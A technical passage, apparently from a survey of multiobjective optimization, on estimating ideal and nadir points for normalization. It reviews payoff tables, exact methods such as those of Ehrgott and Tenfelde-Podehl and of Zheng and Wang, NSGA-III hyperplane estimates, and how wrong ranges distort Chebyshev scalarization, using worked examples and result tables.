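Isermann and Steuer (1987), in *Computational experience concerning payoff tables and minimum criterion values*, tested the shortcut on linear problems small enough for a computer program to list every Pareto-optimal corner of the feasible set. The list gave the true nadir point for comparison. They maximize their objectives, so their nadir values are the lowest values on the Pareto front.

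The worked example has four objectives, seven variables and 25 Pareto-optimal corners. Two of the four solutions in the ordinary payoff table are dominated, so the example also includes a lexicographic table.

| | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 | Objective 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best value | 49.17 | 44.25 | 25.50 | 59.60 |
| True nadir value | 3.50 | −35.15 | −28.70 | −4.27 |
| Ordinary payoff table | −25.50 | −12.75 | −25.50 | 0.00 |
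| Lexicographic payoff table | 6.67 | −12.75 | −25.50 | 1.62 |

Six of the 25 corners have at least one value worse than the ordinary table's estimate. With the lexicographic table, the number rises to 12, and Isermann and Steuer conclude that the tie-break made the estimate worse.

The lexicographic table is better for Chebyshev scalarization, where only relative errors in the ranges matter. The ordinary table estimates the first range at 1.63 times its true length and the second at 0.72 times, so the first objective counts for less than half as much, relative to the second, as the decision maker intended. In the lexicographic table, all four estimates lie between 0.72 and 0.94 times the true length, so the largest distortion between two objectives is a factor of 1.3 instead of 2.3. Counting the excluded corners is more informative if the analyst uses the nadir values as limits.

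Isermann and Steuer then generated ten random problems in each of eight settings. The right-hand sides of the constraints were random integers from 50 to 100. A quarter of the constraint coefficients were zero, and the rest were integers from −1 to 20. To vary how strongly the objectives conflict, they drew the objective coefficients from 0 to 20, from −10 to 20 or from −20 to 20. They also varied the number of objectives and the problem size.

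In the table of results, the hidden share is the part of an objective's true range that lies beyond the payoff table's estimate. The average includes objectives with no error.

| Objectives × constraints × variables | Objective coefficients | Ranges that were wrong | Average hidden share | Largest hidden share per problem, on average | Pareto-optimal corners, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
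| 5 × 10 × 10 | 0 to 20 | 56% | 8.5% | 23% | 54 |
| 5 × 10 × 10 | −10 to 20 | 74% | 15.6% | 35% | 105 |
| 5 × 10 × 10 | −20 to 20 | 74% | 13.1% | 31% | 123 |
| 3 × 10 × 10 | −10 to 20 | 33% | 3.9% | 9% | 19 |
| 7 × 10 × 10 | −10 to 20 | 83% | 12.3% | 33% | 223 |
| 4 × 8 × 8 | −10 to 20 | 48% | 8.4% | 18% | 22 |
| 4 × 16 × 16 | −10 to 20 | 93% | 15.5% | 31% | 294 |
| 4 × 24 × 24 | −10 to 20 | 88% | 14.2% | 29% | 881 |

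The share of wrong ranges rose from a third with three objectives to more than four fifths with seven. Larger problems also had more errors, although the results for 16 and 24 variables were similar. With only ten problems per setting, small differences between rows mean little.

The payoff tables missed about 15% of a range on average, but the errors were uneven. In a typical five-objective problem, the worst range was about a third too short, while about a quarter of the ranges were exact. Uneven errors change the objectives' relative weights, whereas making every range 15% too short would do no harm. An objective whose range is a third too short counts for 1.5 times its intended weight. In one problem that Isermann and Steuer list in detail, the payoff table missed 51% of one objective's range and gave the exact range for two others, so the first counted for about twice as much as it should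 have relative to them.

The share of corners with a value beyond the estimates fell as problems grew, from 18% with eight variables to 2.5% with 24. Isermann and Steuer find this partly encouraging, since the table's ranges cover nearly all the corners. But it also means that very few solutions determine the nadir point. In the largest problems, only about 19 of 881 corners lay beyond the payoff table's estimates, so a random handful of Pareto-optimal corners would probably include none of them.

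### Better methods for linear problems

In a linear problem, a linear function reaches its maximum over the Pareto front at a corner, so the nadir point can be found exactly in a finite number of steps. Isermann and Steuer compare three ways to do this.

The simplest method is to list all Pareto-optimal corners and take the worst value of each objective, as Isermann and Steuer did in their experiment. They consider this too slow for all but fairly small problems. Another method adds the condition for Pareto optimality as constraints. A solution of a linear problem is Pareto-optimal exactly when it is optimal for some weighted sum of the objectives with positive weights, so the weights become additional variables. The new problem has roughly twice as many rows and columns. One constraint also multiplies the unknown weights by the unknown solution, which makes the problem nonlinear, and Isermann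 and Steuer rule this method out for large problems.

The approach they recommend moves from corner to corner along Pareto-optimal edges. It works because such edges connect all the Pareto-optimal corners. For an objective to be maximized, the procedure is as follows:

1. Start at any Pareto-optimal corner and follow Pareto-optimal edges along which the objective gets worse.
2. When no such edge remains, cut off all solutions with better values than the current one.
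3. Look for another Pareto-optimal edge that crosses the cut and leads to worse values. If there is one, follow it and continue from step 1. If there is none, the current value is the nadir value.

In Isermann and Steuer's four-objective example, the search for the first nadir value starts at 6.67 and gets stuck at 3.60. After the cut, another edge leads to 3.50, the true value. They report no running times. They call the procedure "not especially economical" but consider it the only exact method then available with any promise for large problems.

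*A Heuristic for Estimating Nadir Criterion Values in Multiple Objective Linear Programming* (Korhonen, Salo and Steuer, 1997) describes a similar method, but without the guarantee. The method moves across the front along a reference direction, chosen to worsen the objective as much as possible, rather than examining edges. It repeats this until it reaches a local worst point, then adds a cutting plane and looks for a new direction. In the paper's computational tests, the estimates were much better than those from payoff tables. The method is still a heuristic, because failing to find another direction doesn't prove that none exists.

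Alves and Costa (2009), in *An exact method for computing the nadir values*, prove that a value is the nadir value by searching among weights. They start from the worst value found so far, usually the one from the payoff table, and determine which weights in a weighted sum would lead to Pareto-optimal solutions with an even worse value. If there are none, the current value is the nadir value. Otherwise they pick some of those weights, compute a new solution and repeat.

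Later methods work with objective values instead of the original variables, because problems usually have far fewer objectives than variables. Liu and Ehrgott start with a simple region that contains all attainable objective vectors and repeatedly cut away parts that no solution can reach. They stop early when bounds show the remaining parts cannot contain a better answer. On random test problems, their algorithms were up to about ten times faster than comparable ones.

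### An exact method that leaves out one objective

Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl (2003) compute the nadir point exactly by using a property of the solutions that determine it. For example, if we are minimizing cost, noise and weight, the heaviest Pareto-optimal design must still be Pareto-optimal when we compare only cost and noise.

To see why, let x be the heaviest Pareto-optimal design, and suppose another design is at least as good as x on cost and noise and better on one of them. Then some design y beats x in this way and is Pareto-optimal on cost and noise. If several designs have the same cost and noise as y, let y be the lightest. This makes y Pareto-optimal on all three objectives. Since x is also Pareto-optimal, y cannot dominate it, so y must be heavier than x. This contradicts the choice of x as the heaviest Pareto-optimal design.

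The nadir value for weight can therefore come from a two-objective problem. One way to solve it is to minimize cost repeatedly under an ever tighter limit on noise:

1. With no limit, the cheapest design is B, with a noise of 3 and a weight of 5.
2. With noise below 3, the cheapest is D, with a noise of 1 and a weight of 9.
3. With noise below 1, only C remains, with a noise of 0 and a weight of 4.
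4. No design has noise below 0, so the search ends.

The largest weight among B, D and C is 9, which the payoff table missed. Repeating the procedure without cost and then without noise gives 6 for both. If designs tie on cost at any step, the solver has to choose the one with the least noise and, if they tie on noise too, the lightest.

The analyst must record the value of the objective that the search ignores. A simpler method computes the nadir point of each pair of objectives and takes the worst value found for each objective, but this gives (5, 6, 6) again. D is Pareto-optimal only in the pair of cost and noise, and the nadir point of that pair doesn't include a value for weight. The same method gives (7, 7, 7) instead of (11, 8, 7) for Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl's network.

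Their demonstrations are small. In a second network problem, the method finds seven of the nine Pareto-optimal cost vectors, which is enough to determine the exact nadir point. In a three-objective linear problem, each of the three subproblems is a linear program in which the relative weight of two objectives varies from 0 to 1. Standard software can trace all the solutions as the weight changes. The method saves more work in combinatorial problems such as network design, where most algorithms at the time could list all Pareto-optimal solutions only for two objectives.

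The same property holds for any number of objectives, but the computation grows quickly. With p objectives, the analyst must completely solve p problems with p − 1 objectives each. Kirlik and Sayın (2015), in *Computing the nadir point for multiobjective discrete optimization problems*, search a space of p − 2 dimensions for each component. As in the example, the search leaves out one objective, minimizes another, and needs a limit on each of the remaining p − 2. The number of limits to vary therefore rises from one with three objectives to eight with ten. If each of those eight could take 100 values, there would be 10^16 combinations without further shortcuts. Özpeynirci (2017), in *On Nadir Points of Multiobjective Integer Programming Problems*, reduces the search by proving that the relevant solutions can lie only in certain places.

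An analyst may not need the exact nadir value. *Finding nadir points in multi-objective integer programs* (Köksalan and Lokman, 2015) gives a version of its exact algorithm that stops once the bounds on the nadir point reach a chosen accuracy. In the machine-part example, B is the best choice whenever the nadir value for weight is between 8.57 and 18, so bounds of 8.6 and 12 would be enough to choose B.

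These methods rely on a finite number of steps. If noise takes only whole-number values, each new limit is at least one unit tighter, so the search must end. A curved continuous front has no smallest step, and the worst solution may lie between any two that the search has found. Zheng and Wang tested a newer exact method on 720 instances of four discrete problems in *Boundary Decomposition for Finding Nadir Objective Vector in Multi-Objective Discrete Optimization*, and it was generally faster than earlier exact methods. Their proof that it terminates also requires a finite front.

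For convex problems with curved fronts, Liu and Ehrgott approximate the front to a chosen accuracy, but even a close approximation can give a poor estimate of the nadir point. Suppose that at the low-cost end of the front, the last 0.001 reduction in cost adds 100 pounds of weight. An approximation with an error of 0.01 in cost may include or omit that stretch, so the estimated nadir value for weight could be wrong by 100 pounds. If the problem isn't convex, the solver may also fail to find the true minimum in any of the steps.

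### Payoff tables in current practice

Payoff tables are still common, and the estimates they give are sometimes called the nadir point. *Generalized Normal Constraint (GNC)* (2026) first calls its estimate a "pseudo-nadir point" and later the nadir point. *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making* (2026) defines the nadir point as the highest values in the payoff table, while noting that some authors distinguish this from the real one. It also states that normalization places the whole front in a box with sides of length 1. This can be false with three or more objectives. In the machine-part example, D would lie at 1.8 on the weight axis.

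The legacy documentation for DESDEO, an open-source Python library for multiobjective optimization, warns that a payoff table should estimate the ideal point well but "can be very inaccurate for the nadir". It still recommends a payoff table, with the results rounded outward to two decimals, as the default estimate for both points. The code minimizes each objective once and does not break ties itself, so unless the chosen solver does, the nadir estimate can be too high as well as too low.

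As a precaution, the library has an option to move each nadir value outward by 5% of its estimated range. This can help an analyst who uses the nadir values as limits, but it doesn't change which solution is best under the normalized Chebyshev formula, because it lengthens every range by the same factor.

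## How are the two points estimated when the objectives can only be sampled?

The exact methods for the nadir point need a solver that guarantees an optimum. In many problems no such solver exists, because the objectives can only be evaluated by running a simulation or a physical test. Evolutionary algorithms are a common choice for these problems. They keep a population of solutions, create new ones by combining and altering the old ones, and retain the better ones. Many of them compare solutions on normalized objectives, so they need estimates of both points long before they have found the Pareto front.

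### The best and worst values so far

The simplest estimate of the ideal point is the best value found so far for each objective. The simplest estimate of the nadir point is the worst value of each objective among the non-dominated solutions, those that no other solution found so far dominates. The table shows both estimates during a short search for the machine part. Designs A to F are from earlier, and G is new.

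| Design found | Values | Estimated ideal point | Estimated nadir point |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | (10, 12, 12) | (10, 12, 12) | (10, 12, 12) |
| E | (3, 3.5, 3.5) | (3, 3.5, 3.5) | (3, 3.5, 3.5) |
| A | (0, 4, 6) | (0, 3.5, 3.5) | (3, 4, 6) |
| C | (4, 6, 0) | (0, 3.5, 0) | (4, 6, 6) |
| D | (9, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (9, 6, 6) |
| G | (60, 0.05, 5) | (0, 0.05, 0) | (60, 6, 6) |
| B | (5, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 0) | (9, 6, 6) |

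Each new design either moves the ideal estimate closer to (0, 0, 0) or leaves it unchanged. The nadir estimate can move either way, falling when E dominates F and rising when the search finds D. It is correct after D, wrong after G and correct again after B, but the analyst cannot tell which of these stages the search has reached.

Algorithms differ in which solutions they use to estimate the two points. For the ideal point, some take the best values from the current population only, but He and colleagues prefer to keep a running record, because several popular algorithms can discard the solution with the best value. For the nadir point, some use the whole population, including dominated solutions. This avoids comparing every pair of solutions, but a design like F can then set the range.

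### Dominance-resistant solutions

G is a dominance-resistant solution. B is better than G on all three objectives and 55 pounds lighter. But until the search finds B, G is the cheapest known design, so no known design dominates it. Such solutions become more common as the number of objectives grows, because a solution can survive by being nearly best on only one of them.

One such solution can change which design is chosen. Before G appears, E has the lowest normalized Chebyshev score with equal weights, 0.583. G widens the weight range from 9 pounds to 60, so each pound counts for about a seventh of what it should. D, the heaviest of the original five designs, then has the lowest score, 0.167.

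Bhattacharjee and colleagues proposed a filter for this, which He and colleagues describe. It discards any non-dominated solution whose value on some objective exceeds the mean by more than six standard deviations, then estimates the nadir point from the rest. Suppose a search finds 100 non-dominated designs, and 99 of them have the same mean weight (4.2 pounds) and spread as the original five. If the last design weighs 60 pounds, the cutoff is about 42 pounds, so the filter removes that design.

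But the filter can miss outliers, because they also raise the mean and the standard deviation. With three 60-pound designs among the 100, the cutoff rises to about 66 pounds and the filter keeps all three. It also keeps a single 20-pound design, and a range of 20 is enough to make D win. No value in a set of n can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean, so the filter never removes anything from a set of 37 or fewer.

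Other rules rely on earlier estimates. At regular intervals, one rule takes the lower of the previous and current nadir estimates. This prevents a sudden jump caused by G, but also the correct jump from 4 to 9 when the search finds D. Another rule discards every solution outside the box between the estimated ideal and nadir points. If the estimate for weight is still 5, as in the payoff table, this rule discards D.

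All these rules can be wrong, because a dominance-resistant solution can't be distinguished from an extreme Pareto-optimal one until the search finds a solution that dominates it. For example, if B were not feasible, G would be Pareto-optimal and the true nadir value for weight would be 60.

### The NSGA-III hyperplane

NSGA-III, a widely used evolutionary algorithm for problems with many objectives, estimates the nadir point from a few extreme solutions instead of the whole non-dominated set. With the estimated ideal point subtracted from all values, it works as follows:

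1. For each objective, find the solution whose largest shortfall on the *other* objectives is smallest. For weight, this is a design that does well on both cost and noise, however heavy it is.
2. Fit a plane through these extreme solutions. With more than three objectives, this is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane in more dimensions.
3. Read off where the plane crosses each axis. These intercepts are the estimated ranges, and adding the ideal values gives the nadir estimate.

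If the extreme solutions are e_1, ..., e_k, the intercepts a_1, ..., a_k satisfy

e_i1 / a_1 + ... + e_ik / a_k = 1 for every i.

This is a system of linear equations in the quantities 1/a_j.

The plane helps when the search has not quite reached the corners of the front. On the front f_1 + f_2 + f_3 = 1, with all values nonnegative, suppose the extreme solutions found so far are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The worst value of each objective among them gives a nadir estimate of (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), but the plane through them gives the correct (1, 1, 1).

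The fit can fail, as it does for the five original designs. The extreme solution for weight is D, since neither its cost nor its noise exceeds 1. For cost it is E, which has the smallest maximum of weight and noise, and for noise it is also E. This leaves only two distinct points, which are too few to determine a plane in three dimensions.

Even three distinct points can give a useless plane. *Runtime Analyses of NSGA-III on Many-Objective Problems* (Opris, Dang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of (2, 1, 2), (1, 0, 3) and (0, 2, 0). These points lie on the plane −x_1 + 4x_2 + 3x_3 = 8, which crosses the first axis at −8. A negative range would reverse the objective, making worse values look better.

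The original description of NSGA-III did not cover such cases. Blank, Deb and Roy (2019), in *Investigating the Normalization Procedure of NSGA-III*, added safeguards, which He and colleagues summarize and Opris and colleagues give as pseudocode with minor changes:

- The extreme solutions of the previous generation remain candidates, so that the estimate does not jump when the population loses one of them.
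- The algorithm rejects the plane if the extreme solutions do not determine one, if an intercept is close to zero or negative, or if the nadir estimate is worse than the worst value seen so far.
- After a rejection, it uses the worst values among the non-dominated solutions.
- If a range is still almost zero, as after the second step of the machine-part search, it includes dominated solutions too.

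For the five designs, this fallback gives the true nadir point, (9, 6, 6). But it is the same estimate that G distorted, so dominance-resistant solutions become a problem again whenever the fit fails.

The extreme solutions can themselves be dominance-resistant, because the search for an objective's extreme solution almost ignores that objective. For example, a design with the values (900, 0.99, 0.99) would replace D as the extreme solution for weight. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues add a small penalty, 0.01 times the ignored objective, to the distance measured on the other objectives. D then scores about 1.5 and the 900-pound design about 10.4, so D, with the lower score, remains the extreme solution.

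### When the front has the wrong shape

A plane can also pass every check and give the wrong ranges. Take the front f_1 + f_2 + f_3 = 2, where each value lies between 0 and 1. The ideal point is (0, 0, 0) and the nadir point is (1, 1, 1). The front is a triangle with its corners at (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), so it points the opposite way from the triangle in the previous example. NSGA-III selects the middle of each side:

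(1, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 1).

The plane through these points contains the whole front, so it fits perfectly. But it crosses the axes at 2, well outside the front, which makes the nadir estimate (2, 2, 2). The check against the worst values seen detects this error only if all those values are below 2, which is unlikely if the search started from poor solutions.

Doubling all three ranges does not change the Chebyshev choice, but the plane can also overestimate the ranges by different factors, which can change it. Suppose f_3 can go up to 2 while f_1 and f_2 still stop at 1, so the true nadir point is (1, 1, 2). The extreme solution for f_3 is then (0, 0, 2), which lies on the same plane, so the estimate is still (2, 2, 2). The estimated ranges of f_1 and f_2 are twice their true length, and the range of f_3 is exact. With equal weights, the solution moves from (0.5, 0.5,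 1) to (0.67, 0.67, 0.67), as if the decision maker had asked for double weight on f_3.

He and colleagues conclude that the hyperplane recovers the nadir point on flat triangular fronts whose corners lie on the axes, a shape they consider unrealistic. They recommend allowing for both orientations, as one existing method does. That method collects the solution with the best value of each objective and the solution closest to each axis, then takes the worst value of each objective among these solutions. The estimate is exact for the machine part, where the candidates are A, B, C and D, and on the front f_1 + f_2 + f_3 = 2.

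The theory of NSGA-III provides little support for the hyperplane. Opris and colleagues proved the first bounds on how long the algorithm takes to find the whole Pareto front with more than three objectives. But they set the smallest acceptable intercept at or above the largest possible objective value. A plane can then pass the checks only if every intercept equals that largest value, so in practice the algorithm they analyze relies on the fallback.

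### Searching for the worst Pareto-optimal solutions

Only a few solutions determine the nadir point, so another approach is to focus the search on them. *A Hybrid Integrated Multi-Objective Optimization Procedure for Estimating Nadir Point* (Deb, Miettinen and Sharma, 2009) changes the selection rule of an evolutionary algorithm to favor solutions with the best or worst values of each objective. Once the nadir estimate has changed by no more than 0.5% over 20 generations, the procedure also starts a local search from the worst solution on each objective.

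The local search has two levels. The inner level takes a reference point and finds a Pareto-optimal solution for it with an augmented Chebyshev formula. The outer level moves the reference point to make that solution as bad as possible on the chosen objective. On one three-objective problem, the procedure found the known nadir point of (5, 4.6, −14.25) to two decimals and stopped after 87 generations. Deb and colleagues ran it ten times on each of eight problems and got similar estimates each time, but they gave no proof that it finds the nadir point.

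### Boundary decomposition

*Boundary Decomposition for Nadir Objective Vector Estimation* (Zheng and Wang, 2024) presents a method with the same two-level structure, but with a proof. The method starts from the property that Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl used in their exact method: the heaviest Pareto-optimal design is still Pareto-optimal when we compare only cost and noise. A Chebyshev formula with zero weight on the first objective, mass, can therefore find that design.

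For objective i, the inner search solves what they call a boundary subproblem:

minimize over x: the maximum over j of w_j ((1 − α) f_j(x) + α · f̄(x) − z_j), with w_i = 0.

Here f̄(x) is the average of all objectives at x, including objective i. The point z is a reference point such as the ideal point, and α is a small positive number. The other weights are nonnegative, and at least one is positive. The outer search varies these weights to find the inner solution with the worst value of objective i.

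With α close to zero, the machine part shows how this works for weight. Let the weights on cost and noise add up to 1:

| Weight on noise | Inner solution | Added weight in pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | B | 5 |
| 0.25 to 0.857 | D | 9 |
| Above 0.857 | C | 4 |

The outer search therefore ends at D and gives the correct nadir value of 9. Three or more objectives need an outer search because no single setting of the weights, chosen in advance, is guaranteed to give the correct nadir value. With two objectives, only one weight can differ from zero, so one optimization per objective is enough.

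The proof resembles Miettinen's proof for Chebyshev scalarization. We choose the weights so that D's weighted shortfalls on cost and noise both equal 1. A design with a lower score would then be better than D on both. The inner solution is always Pareto-optimal, so it can't be heavier than D. It would therefore dominate D, which is impossible.

The average term breaks ties, as the sum does in the augmented Chebyshev formula. Without it, a design's weight would have no effect in the subproblem, and the solution might be a needlessly heavy design that matches D on cost and noise.

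### The conditions and the trade-off limit

The guarantee requires three things. First, after the averaging, the reference point must be no worse on the other objectives than the solution sought, which is true of the ideal point. Second, both searches must find true optima. Third, the solution that determines the nadir value must have a finite trade-off rate, and α must be small enough for that rate.

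The trade-off rate M measures how extreme a solution is. For each feasible alternative, we divide its largest gain over the solution on any objective by its largest loss on any other, and M is the highest of these ratios. In normalized units, moving from D to E gains 0.667 on weight and loses at most 0.417 on another objective, a ratio of 1.6. No other alternative to D gives a higher ratio, so M is 1.6 for D.

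Users do not set α directly. They choose a limit μ, the largest increase in one objective that they would accept for a decrease of one unit in another, and the method sets

α = k / ((k − 1) μ + k),

where k is the number of objectives. With three objectives and μ = 100, α is about 0.015. If μ is at least M, the method can find the solution. If μ is smaller, the method may treat the solution as dominated, and the result is a nadir point for the trade-offs that the user considers acceptable.

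Suppose we add a design H = (100, 1, 0.99) to the five original designs. It is Pareto-optimal only because it is slightly quieter than D, but this raises the true nadir value for weight to 100. With ranges of 100, 6 and 6, moving from H to D improves normalized weight by 0.91 and worsens normalized noise by 0.0017, a ratio of about 546 to 1. With μ = 1,000, the method keeps H and estimates the nadir value for weight at 100, and the normalized Chebyshev formula with equal weights then selects D. With μ = 100, the method excludes H and estimates the value at 9, and the same formula selects B.

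When we set the limit, we make explicitly a judgment that is implicit in the six-sigma filter and the box rule. But μ applies to normalized objectives, so its meaning depends on ranges that the method is still estimating. If we measured H with the old range of 9 pounds, its rate would be about 6,070 to 1, and even μ = 1,000 would exclude it.

### How well boundary decomposition works

When the objectives can only be sampled, Zheng and Wang use evolutionary methods for both searches. These methods do not guarantee true optima, so the proof no longer ensures an exact answer.

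They compared this version with two other methods on 28 problem instances with three, five or eight objectives, with 30 runs on each. ECR-NSGA-II takes the worst values in a population selected to favor extreme solutions. DNPE searches for one extreme solution per objective, using a distance with a penalty. All three methods had the same number of function evaluations. The error combines the errors on all objectives, each as a fraction of the true range, so an error of 1 on a single objective means the estimate is off by that objective's whole range.

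| Problem | Objectives | ECR-NSGA-II | DNPE | Boundary decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New test problem with a flat front (TN1) | 3 | 2.23 | 0.203 | below 0.001 |
| The same | 8 | 12.7 | 0.168 | 0.022 |
| New test problem with a bent front (TN2) | 3 | 1.46 | 0.223 | below 0.001 |
| Distances to several points (MP-DMP) | 5 | 0.357 | 0.767 | 0.013 |
| Distances to several lines (ML-DMP) | 3 | 80.8 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
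| Engineering design problem (RE3-4-7) | 3 | 0.133 | 0.545 | 0.079 |

Boundary decomposition had a significantly lower error than ECR-NSGA-II on 27 of the 28 instances and tied on the other. It beat DNPE on 26 and lost on two. Its mean error was below 5% on all but two instances, both engineering problems whose true front is unknown.

The count of wins somewhat overstates the advantage of boundary decomposition, because 12 of the 28 instances come from four problems that Zheng and Wang designed to expose the weaknesses of earlier estimates. On a broader set of 56 instances from standard collections, boundary decomposition was significantly worse than ECR-NSGA-II on six and than DNPE on seven, mostly by small margins. A payoff table built from the population did better than boundary decomposition on nine of the original 28 instances, always by less than 0.03, but its error on the other instances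 reached 12.9. So the main benefit of boundary decomposition is that it avoids very large errors.

Another of their tests separates the estimation rule from the quality of the search. Zheng and Wang took 225 points directly from a known Pareto front with a nadir point of (1, 1, 1.5) and gave them to ten variants of earlier rules. The worst point for the third objective, (0.9, 0.7, 1.5), is far from every axis. All ten variants missed it and estimated the nadir value for that objective at between 1 and 1.39 instead of 1.5. Taking the worst value among the 225 points would have been correct. The rules failed because they use only a subset of the solutions, selected to guard against dominance-resistant ones, and that subset excluded this point.

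The method takes longer to run, about 22 seconds against 7 to 11 on the three-objective version of TN1. If each function evaluation is a slow simulation, this difference matters little and the number of evaluations matters more. The tests allowed 180,000 evaluations for three objectives and 480,000 for eight.

### The exact version for discrete problems

The guarantee holds in full if the solutions are discrete and an exact solver is available. Zheng and Wang's 2025 version for such problems replaces the evolutionary outer search with one that rules out regions until none are left.

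In the machine part example, equal weights on cost and noise give D as the inner solution, with a cost of 1 and a noise of 1. No design has both values below 1, because it would have had a lower score than D. No Pareto-optimal design heavier than D has both values at 1 or above, because D would dominate it. That leaves two regions to search, one where only cost is below 1 and one where only noise is. Before searching each region, the algorithm uses the solver to check whether the region contains a design heavier than D. Neither does, so D's weight, 9, is the nadir value for weight.

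This version avoids the circularity in μ by normalizing the objectives with the worst feasible values, which the solver can compute at the start. Its tests use μ = 1,000,000, which is high enough to exclude very little.

The tests compared boundary decomposition with the exact methods of Kirlik and Sayın, Köksalan and Lokman, and Özpeynirci. They covered assignment, knapsack, shortest-path and general integer linear problems, in 24 settings with 30 random instances each, and every method had one hour per objective. Boundary decomposition ran out of time on 3 of the 720 instances, Köksalan and Lokman's method on 141, Kirlik and Sayın's on 205 and Özpeynirci's on 338.

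Most of the difference is on problems with five objectives. For five-objective knapsack problems with 50 items, the method's median time was 542 seconds, while each of the other methods timed out on at least 24 of the 30 instances. With three or four objectives, Köksalan and Lokman's method was often about as fast, and in two of the 24 settings it was significantly faster.

### When the ideal point is hard to find

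The best value so far is a good estimate of the ideal point only if the search can reach the ends of the front. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Ideal Objective Vector Estimation for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization*, show that it can fail badly on biased problems, where evenly spread solutions produce very unevenly spread objective values. One of their examples has two variables between 0 and 1 and the objectives

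f_1 = x_1 + x_2^0.3 and f_2 = (1 − x_1) + x_2^0.3.

The Pareto front lies at x_2 = 0. The second term falls below 0.1 only when x_2 is below 0.00046, which happens for about one in 2,150 random solutions. It falls below 0.01 for about one in 4.6 million. In other problems, random solutions land near the middle of the front and rarely near its ends, where the ideal values are. Zheng and colleagues found such patterns in a truss design problem and a knapsack problem, whereas on popular test problems even random solutions come close to the ideal point.

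An older remedy is to make the estimate deliberately optimistic. Ishibuchi and colleagues subtract a margin from the best value so far and shrink that margin steadily to zero during the search. Many algorithms search along rays that start at the estimated ideal point, so if that point is too high, they direct no effort at the better values beyond it. Lowering the point extends the search past the current ends of the population. Ishibuchi and colleagues got much better results on knapsack problems this way. A later study, which He and colleagues also review, found that a permanently optimistic estimate favors exploring new regions, a cautious one favors improving known regions, and each works well only on some problems. Shrinking the margin worked on a wider range of problems. But the final estimate is still the best value found, so the method helps only if the search reaches better solutions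 before the margin reaches zero.

Zheng and colleagues instead run a separate search for each ideal value alongside the main algorithm and add the solutions to its population. For objective i, the search minimizes

(1 − α) f_i(x) + α · (average of the other objectives).

The average breaks ties, as in Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl's version of the payoff table, but it introduces a small error in the ideal value.

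When every range is 1, that error is at most α / (1 − α). To see why, let p be a Pareto-optimal solution with the ideal value of f_i. The solution x found by the search scores no worse than p, so (1 − α) times its shortfall on f_i is at most α times the difference between p and x in the average of the other objectives. That difference is at most 1, which gives the bound. For a tolerance of 5%, α is about 0.048.

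They added these searches to three recent evolutionary algorithms and tested them on 16 new biased problems, without increasing the total number of function evaluations. The error in the ideal point was significantly lower in 46 of the 48 comparisons, with one tie and one negligible loss. On the most difficult problem, which has three objectives, the three algorithms' errors fell from 2.67, 1.58 and 0.135 to 0.012, 0.005 and 0.003. An error of 2.67 means that at least one estimated ideal value was worse than the true nadir value.

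These problems were built to be difficult for the usual estimate, so the gains are better evidence that it can fail than that it usually does. The extra searches used between 10% and 57% of the function evaluations, depending on the problem and the algorithm.

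## How much harm does wrong normalization do, and what reduces it?

Normalization usually helps an evolutionary search when the objectives have very different ranges, but it can make the search worse when the estimates of the ideal and nadir points are poor. Most experiments measure how well an algorithm covers the Pareto front, or a chosen part of it. Few test which single solution Chebyshev scalarization would select, so some of the results apply only indirectly to that choice.

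### MOEA/D with and without normalization

In the best-known experiment, Ishibuchi and colleagues (2017, reviewed by He and colleagues) tested MOEA/D, an evolutionary algorithm that splits a problem into many single-objective problems, each with its own weights, and keeps the best solution found for each. The basic version does not normalize. They added a simple normalization that estimates the ideal and nadir points from the non-dominated solutions in the current population, then divides each shortfall by the estimated range plus a constant ε, which prevents division by zero.

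They used problems with 3 to 10 objectives and ran each algorithm 51 times per problem. The score was the hypervolume, the volume of objective space that the solutions dominate, up to a fixed reference point. The table shows the effect of normalization with ε = 0.000001.

| Test problems | True range of objective i | Effect on MOEA/D |
|---|---|---|
| DTLZ1–4 | Equal for all objectives | Worse in nearly all cases |
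| WFG4–9, 3 or 5 objectives | 2i | Better |
| WFG4–9, 8 or 10 objectives | 2i | Mostly worse |
| DTLZ1–4, rescaled | 10^(i−1) | Poor results without normalization |
| DTLZ1–4, "deceptive" version | Equal on the front, very different elsewhere | Good results without normalization |

The WFG results show that normalization does not always help when objectives have different ranges. With ten objectives, the longest range is ten times the shortest, yet normalization still did more harm than good. Algorithms with more elaborate estimates also performed poorly on the deceptive problems. NSGA-III, which fits a hyperplane, did much worse on two of them with eight or ten objectives.

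When Ishibuchi and colleagues reversed the sign of every objective, MOEA/D with normalization beat all the other algorithms on most problems, for reasons that remained unexplained. These included some problems whose objectives had equal ranges and so needed no normalization.

### Ranges close to zero

Ishibuchi and colleagues traced the harm to the first few generations. On the ten-objective DTLZ1 problem, the true range of every objective is 0.5, but some early estimates were about 0.2 and others were above 5. On a ten-objective WFG problem, some estimates were close to zero while others were about 3. Within ten generations the population had lost much of its diversity.

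Their numerical example shows what a very short range does. Suppose the non-dominated solutions have values between 0.10 and 0.11 on some objective, and another solution has the value 1.00. Its normalized shortfall is

(1.00 − 0.10) / (0.01 + 0.000001) = 89.99.

Under the Chebyshev formula with equal weights, this objective would almost certainly determine the solution's score, however good the solution was on everything else.

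He and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a wrong scale misdirects the search, and the solutions it finds make the nadir estimate worse. They add that early estimates are especially likely to be wrong on problems with many local optima, where a search can get stuck far from the front.

The machine part shows how the loop works. Suppose a search has found only A = (0, 4, 6) and E = (3, 3.5, 3.5). The estimated range for cost is 0.5, a twelfth of its true length. The search then finds C = (4, 6, 0), the quietest design. The ideal value for noise falls to 0, but C costs 2.5 more than the cheapest known design, so its normalized shortfall on cost is 5. The largest normalized shortfall is 1 for both A and E. If the search uses equal weights and can keep only two designs, it discards C. But C determines the nadir value for cost, so without it the estimated range stays at 0.5, and the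 search will reject the next expensive design for the same reason. The loop ends only when the search finds a cheaper design, such as B, which widens the range by lowering the ideal value for cost.

### How far these results apply to Chebyshev scalarization

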